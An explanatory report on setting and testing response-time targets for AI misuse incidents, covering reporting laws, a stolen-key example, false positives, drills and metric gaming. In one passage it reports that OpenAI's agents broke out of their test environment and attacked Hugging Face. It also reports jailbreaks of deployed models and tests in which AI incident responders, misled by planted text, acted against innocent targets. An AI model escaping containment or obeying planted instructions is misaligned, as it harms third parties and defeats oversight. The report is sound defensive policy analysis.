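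SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, so it could send a short notice immediately and complete it later. But developers have little reason to do this, since the law treats a report on day 15 the same as one on day one.

A useful first notice can be very short. When attackers are using a supplier's stolen login tokens, for example, the notice could name the supplier, tell customers to reset their tokens, give a telephone number, and say that the investigation has only begun. It doesn't need to explain how the attackers got in or who was at fault, so it gives a plaintiff much less to use in court. It should also go directly to potential victims, as Anthropic's warnings did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

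People who receive too many false alarms will start to ignore warnings. But a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken freeze or ban. A company that resets its passwords unnecessarily loses an afternoon of work, and the sender can withdraw the warning as soon as the facts change.

There is little direct evidence that early notices reduce harm from AI misuse, because no AI law has required notice within hours. Experience with bank fraud supports the idea. In one case, an account was frozen after a report from a Missouri home buyer, and the freeze also saved a payment that an Oregon city sent to the same account a month later.

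### Proposals to widen and sort the reports

GovAI's seven headline recommendations deal mainly with which incidents companies must report and what happens next, and none sets a deadline in hours. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near-misses and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. These changes would remove the main reasons California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and could have required a report on the events of 4 July. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data companies must keep, and verified plans for fixing failures.

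Its proposal for more reliable agent attribution could save the most time. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its own agents had broken out of their test environment less than two weeks before, but nobody connected the two for another four days. If Hugging Face could have traced the agents to OpenAI, it could have called the company on the day it detected them. Attackers would try to remove anything that identified their agents, so attribution would help less against deliberate misuse, unless a developer could match the attack to activity in its own logs.

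Including near-misses would produce many more reports, so the recipient would need a way to sort them. Ziosi and colleagues list triage of incident information among the choices that California must make early, and they also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A simple rule would be to ask first whether anyone is still in danger. A two-line notice about an attack in progress would then go straight to a duty officer, while a 40-page account of a near-miss could wait for an analyst.

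## Setting and testing response-time targets

None of the AI reporting laws sets a time limit for stopping an attack, so companies and regulators have to choose one themselves. They can work it out from the speed of the harm in eight steps:

1. Name the harm and the event that starts the clock.
2. Estimate the harm curve or, for an attack that yields nothing until it finishes, the time the attack needs.
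3. Choose the share of the harm to avert.
4. Read off the latest response that would still avert that share.
5. Divide the available time among detection, decision and execution.
6. Choose an action that can take effect in the time left for execution.
7. Set a target for the median response time and another for the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 per cent of responses take effect.
8. Test whether real responses meet both targets.

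Choosing how much harm to avert is a value judgement, because a faster response usually needs more staff or causes more false positives. If no available action is fast enough, the defender has to slow the attack down or block it before it starts.

### Worked example: a stolen AI key

In Anthropic's three-week case, thieves used a company's stolen AI key to attack a French retail chain and other organisations. The key's owner may face a large bill, but the theft of other companies' data does more damage, so the response-time target should address that theft. Response time is measured from when the thieves first get into another company's systems.

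The thieves gain little until they have found and copied the data, so the developer needs to know how long that takes. It took two to three hours in Anthropic's cases and at most 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions Palo Alto Networks studied.

If the developer wants to stop 95 per cent of such attacks, 95 per cent of its responses have to take effect before the theft. The 95th-percentile target is therefore the latest time at which a response is still useful, whatever the distribution of response times. For a three-hour attack the target would be three hours, but one hour is safer because some intruders are already much faster and AI will probably speed up the others. If response times follow an exponential distribution, a 95th percentile of one hour corresponds to a median of about 14 minutes. The developer could therefore aim for a median of 15 minutes and a 95th percentile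 of one hour.

The hour might divide like this:

| Step | Time allowed | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 minutes | Software notices that someone is using the key from a new address or for a new purpose, and alerts the duty officer |
| Decision | 5 minutes | The duty officer orders a hold under a rule that managers have already approved |
| Execution | 15 minutes | The hold takes effect on the developer's servers and on partner companies' platforms |

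Detection gets the most time because it probably accounted for most of the three weeks in the real case. If each step overruns in 5 per cent of cases, independently of the others, about 14 per cent of cases overrun on at least one step. Each step therefore has to meet its limit in about 98 per cent of cases, unless time saved at one step makes up for time lost at another.

The developer could limit the key to the owner's usual addresses and block any request that looks like hacking, then replace the key. Anthropic took a similarly reversible step in 2026 after malware stole users' login sessions. According to Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026), the company signed the users out, removed their saved payment methods and told them what had happened. They could then log in again. But ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude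 Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) traces the thefts to infected computers, so anyone who didn't remove the malware could have their next session stolen too.

A hold on the key also leaves the thieves inside the retail chain's network. The formula for uninterrupted attacks counts an interrupted attack as a failure, but thieves with a second stolen key can resume where they stopped. The developer should therefore use the same hour to warn the retail chain, which can expel the thieves.

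### Proposed targets for five kinds of harm

The same procedure gives very different targets for other harms. In the table, "measured" means researchers timed the harm itself, "inferred" means the target also depends on a formula or a few similar cases, and "judgement" means there is too little evidence for either.

| Harm | Clock starts | Median | 95th percentile | First action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
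| Account fraud | Victim gives away a password | 1 hour | 6 hours | Reset the password and hold new payments | Inferred |
| Intrusion | First access to the victim's systems | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Hold the AI key or account and warn the victim | Inferred |
| Spreading code | First infection | 10 seconds | 1 minute | Block the matching traffic automatically | Measured |
| Abusive images | Victim's request | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Hide the image until someone has reviewed it | Judgement |
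| Slow weapons research | First clearly dangerous request | 1 day | 1 week | Restrict the account and start an investigation | Judgement |

The six-hour limit for account fraud comes from the PayPal data, in which fraudulent payments followed the victim's visit to the fake page by 5.19 days on average. If the delays were exponentially distributed, about 95 per cent of the payments would not yet have been made six hours after the visit. The data are from 2018 and 2019, and criminals who automate the next step may now be faster. Once a payment has gone out, the six-hour limit no longer applies, and the bank has to freeze the money before it is moved again, which often happens the same day.

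For spreading code, the target assumes a worm as fast as Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 in a minute and more than 17,000 in two. Most worms are slower, but a defender can't know at the first alert how fast a new one will spread. Slammer's growth rate was measured, but nobody has shown that defenders can reliably meet the target.

The target for images leaves out the time before the victim makes a request, which is often the longest part.

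The weapons target has the least evidence behind it. Clymer and colleagues count only projects that last more than two weeks, so a response within a week would interrupt even the shortest about halfway through. But a week is far too slow to stop a user from getting a single dangerous document, so the developer has to block such documents before delivery.

### Targets that companies have published

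Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the response to an AI incident into three stages. In the first hour, staff contain the harm by blocking known bad inputs, switching on filters or restricting access. Within 24 hours, they extend these measures to similar inputs, using software to find the patterns. Over the following days or weeks, they fix the cause, for example by retraining a filter. They keep monitoring after each stage because a model can respond differently to the same input, so one successful test doesn't prove that a fix works.

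Microsoft's one-hour stage resembles the intrusion target above, but the clock starts later. Staff pass if they can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. A company that overlooked a stolen key for three weeks and then suspended it 40 minutes after declaring an incident would pass. The criterion is still a useful test of whether staff can decide and act quickly, and Microsoft rightly doesn't let them wait until they know the cause.

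DZone's *AI Incident Response Runbook*, written for programmers, instead preserves the evidence first. It sets aside the first hour for copying logs and settings and starts containment between hours one and four, because an engineer who hurries to fix the system may destroy the record of what went wrong. If an intrusion lasts three hours, containment in the fourth hour comes too late. In the stolen-key case, responders can do both at once, because a hold on the key erases nothing and software can save the logs at the same time. The two goals conflict when the only fix is to overwrite the faulty system.

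PurpleSec's *AI Incident Response*, a security company's glossary, lists typical limits of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 24 hours, depending on severity. It also gives a target of detecting severe incidents less than 15 minutes after they begin. Few published targets cover detection. PurpleSec gives no evidence that these times are short enough to prevent any particular harm.

AI developers have committed to less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company sorts, investigates and contains safety incidents, but its incident section sets no time limit for containment. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but confirmation could take a while. Gleave, who runs a non-profit that tests models for several developers, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure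 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these developers dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act.

A shared severity scale might settle some of these disputes. Anthropic has drafted one that rates jailbreaks for hacking from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

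Anthropic's draft sets no response times, and the total score would be a poor basis for them. A powerful jailbreak that one trusted tester has kept secret could get the same total as a weaker one that anybody can copy from a website. The public jailbreak is more urgent because people may already be using it. A developer could set its deadline mainly by the two scores that measure how quickly a jailbreak can spread and become an attack, and use the other two scores to decide how drastic the response should be.

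### What false positives cost

Every target in the table depends on a detector that also flags innocent people, and the number wrongly flagged grows with the number of users. Suppose an AI service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are abusers. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 abusers and about 100,000 innocent users.

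If the company bans everyone the detector flags and takes a week to hear each appeal, innocent users lose almost 17 million hours of access in total. If it reviews each case before acting, at 15 minutes a case, a team of 20 needs more than seven months to finish, and the abusers carry on in the meantime.

The company could instead pause the flagged accounts for ten minutes while a slower automatic check reads each account's recent history. Innocent users would lose about 17,000 hours in all, a thousandth of what they would lose to the bans. If the slower check confirms 95 per cent of the abusers and clears 99 per cent of the innocent users, about 940 abusers and 1,000 innocent users will still be flagged. A team of 20 can review these accounts in about three days and ban only the abusers it confirms. During the review, the company can block risky requests from these accounts and allow the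 rest.

These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the same words, the slower check will clear hardly anyone. The slower check's errors let about 50 abusers go, in addition to the ten the detector missed.

With this detector, for every abuser paused for ten minutes, innocent users lose a total of about 17 hours of access. That loss is easier to justify if the abuser is hacking a hospital than if they are writing spam. How often the detector runs also matters. If it runs once a day and its mistakes fall on people at random, it flags the average user about once every 1,000 days. Most people would tolerate a ten-minute pause every few years, but not a ban.

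A company can also reduce the service rather than stop it. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the block was a mistake, the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This matters because Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless.

### Saving time before an attack starts

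The five minutes allowed for a decision are realistic only if managers have made most of that decision in advance. They can do this by pre-authorising actions, which a named employee or a program may then take without asking anyone if certain conditions are met. For the stolen key, the rule could let a duty officer place a hold of up to four hours on any key that shows two warning signs. The hold would then end unless a manager renewed it, which protects the owner if the duty officer is wrong and nobody follows up.

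Governments may need such powers too. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes California's law for not providing for emergency response and argues that any federal law should let experts plan for a catastrophic risk and act on it. It doesn't propose a time limit for that response.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows why developers need the means to carry out an order before it arrives. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Most users didn't regain access until 1 July. A developer that can already restrict a model by country, customer type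 or kind of request has less need to cut off everyone.

Staff also need to know whom to call. A developer could keep a tested list of round-the-clock contacts at cloud companies, other AI developers, banks and the police, with a deputy for each. Microsoft recommends that companies name one person to command the response and never punish staff for raising an alarm early. The person in command doesn't have to be the leading technical expert. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system that employees can use to report harmful uses of the company's services.

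Round-the-clock staffing can save more time than any of this. A team that works from nine to five on weekdays is off duty for 76 per cent of the week. If alerts arrive evenly, they wait an average of 15 hours before anyone reads them, and one that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours. Keeping one person on duty at all times requires at least five people working 40 hours a week, which a small company may not be able to afford. Such a company could share a duty team with other companies or let software impose short holds overnight.

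Shared indicators, such as internet addresses that attackers have used before, can eliminate detection delay. Anthropic used them to ban two accounts of a North Korean group before the group sent any requests. Old indicators can mislead, though, because an address attackers once used may now belong to someone innocent. The Frontier Model Forum told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had set up a system for its six members to share information about threats to advanced AI. Sharing between countries is less developed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

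### How many drills it takes

Records of real cases can't prove that a company meets its targets, because they leave out misuse that nobody noticed, which a drill can include. For the stolen key, a red team could use a test key from an unfamiliar address to attack a practice network, without warning the staff on duty. The company would then record when the red team first gained access, when someone first read an alert, when someone ordered a hold on the key, and when the last server stopped accepting it. Some drills should take place at 3 am on a Sunday. In others, the red team should imitate a legitimate customer who has just moved to new servers, to find out how often staff cut off the wrong person.

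To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of its responses will arrive within the hour, a company needs 59 successful drills in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one drill fails, it needs 93 in total. Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year with a scenario specific to AI, but at one a year, 59 drills would take 59 years. A company that automates the red team's part and runs a drill every week would finish in a little over a year, though it would have to vary the attacks so that staff and software don't learn to recognise the test.

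Less frequent tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, can reveal that two managers each expected the other to decide or that a phone number no longer works. *AI Security Priorities* recommends separate playbooks for AI developers, the companies that use their models, and regulators, so a joint exercise could test whether these playbooks are compatible. Some developers already plan for drills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's commitment to hold regular drills for fast-moving emergencies. It scores NVIDIA's incident procedures at 75 per cent, although the passages it quotes contain no target times.

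### How companies can game a target

The easiest way to make response times look shorter is to start the clock late. A company that counts from when it declares an incident, or confirms how severe it is, can improve its figures by delaying that step. PurpleSec's measure of response time starts at detection, so it has the same weakness unless the company also publishes its detection time. The remedy is to use the logs after each case to find when the first harmful act occurred and count from then, even if nobody could have known about it at the time. Stopping the clock before a fix has taken effect everywhere also makes response times look shorter.

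A company can also make its response times look better by closing many easy cases. Suppose it handles 100 cases in a month. Software closes 90 spam accounts in one minute each, and staff take five days to handle each of the other ten cases, which are intrusions. The median is one minute, which doesn't reflect the intrusions at all, while the 95th percentile is five days. If the software closes another 900 spam accounts, the 95th percentile falls to one minute too, although the response to intrusions is as slow as before. Publishing a 95th percentile therefore helps only if the company calculates it separately for each kind of harm and publishes the number of cases.

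Slow cases can disappear from the figures in other ways. A company that counts only closed cases can leave the worst ones open, so it should also count open cases at their current age. If an attacker returns the next day under a new name, the company can count two fast responses instead of one slow one. It could prevent this by reopening the original case whenever the same attacker returns within, say, a week.

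A company can meet its targets honestly and still do harm by blocking far too many people, so it should publish its mistakes alongside its response times. An outside auditor could check a random sample of cases against the logs, since the company has an interest in how it classifies them.

### Whether to automate, prevent or wait

Some security specialists conclude that only automation is fast enough. The argument is strongest for worms, which can infect thousands of machines before anyone reads the alert. Companies that sell security tools say the same about AI-assisted attacks in general. Sophos's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* advises defenders to build in containment from the start and to rehearse a response "that runs at machine speed".

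However, fast automatic responders can act before they have investigated enough. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders in simulated attacks, where some of the evidence contained text planted to mislead them. The fastest, GPT-5.2, took its first containment action after about four steps, when it had investigated only 27 per cent of the case. Sonnet 4.5 waited for more than ten steps and had the lowest false-positive rate, at 45 per cent; the highest was 82.5 per cent. When the models made mistakes, they took roughly two wrong actions for every five correct ones. They usually found the right target but also acted against wrong ones.

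Much stronger models have appeared since then and may show more restraint, but a company should measure this before letting a model act alone. The planted text is another reason for caution, because an attacker who can mislead the responder might get it to shut down an innocent customer. Automation also doesn't make every step quick. In the tests of *AIR*, confirming an incident took a small fraction of the time the AI agent spent on its task, but containing and repairing the damage usually took about as long as the task itself. The case for automation is therefore much stronger for short holds than for bans, deletions or repairs.

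Others prefer to focus on prevention, since even a fast response can come too late. *Rapid Response* (2024), which studied how developers can block new jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, warns that this may not be enough where a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage. A developer can't take back instructions for a dangerous virus once someone has received them. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release, with limits set in advance.

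But prevention also fails. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Broad filters also inconvenience legitimate users even when no one is attacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects advanced AI to cause some incidents despite safeguards, so it calls for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage. Resilience works however fast an attack moves. For example, Slammer spread too fast for anyone to respond in time, but machines that already had Microsoft's fix were safe. However, resilience takes years to build and can't replace a response to an attack under way.

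A third group would accept a slower response to protect people from wrongful action. Circle made this argument about freezing stolen tokens, and the suspension of Fable 5 supports it. Anthropic later found that weaker models could also identify the software flaws described in Amazon's report, so the public may have lost a widely used model for 19 days over a minor jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials had to decide before anyone had tested it. CNAS proposes a permanent government process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, judge their severity and match the response to it. It might even have been faster, because officials would not have had to invent a process during the dispute.

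Delaying action for due process does the most harm when victims are losing something they can't get back. For example, thieves could keep copying a hospital's records during the day investigators need to hear both sides. A short hold on the account can protect the hospital in the meantime, provided that the hearing follows quickly. The account holder should be told the reason for the hold at once, unless that would help an attacker, and should be able to reach a person who can lift it within hours. Where even a brief mistaken hold could endanger someone, as when a hospital's own systems depend on the account, the developer should call the customer before suspending access.
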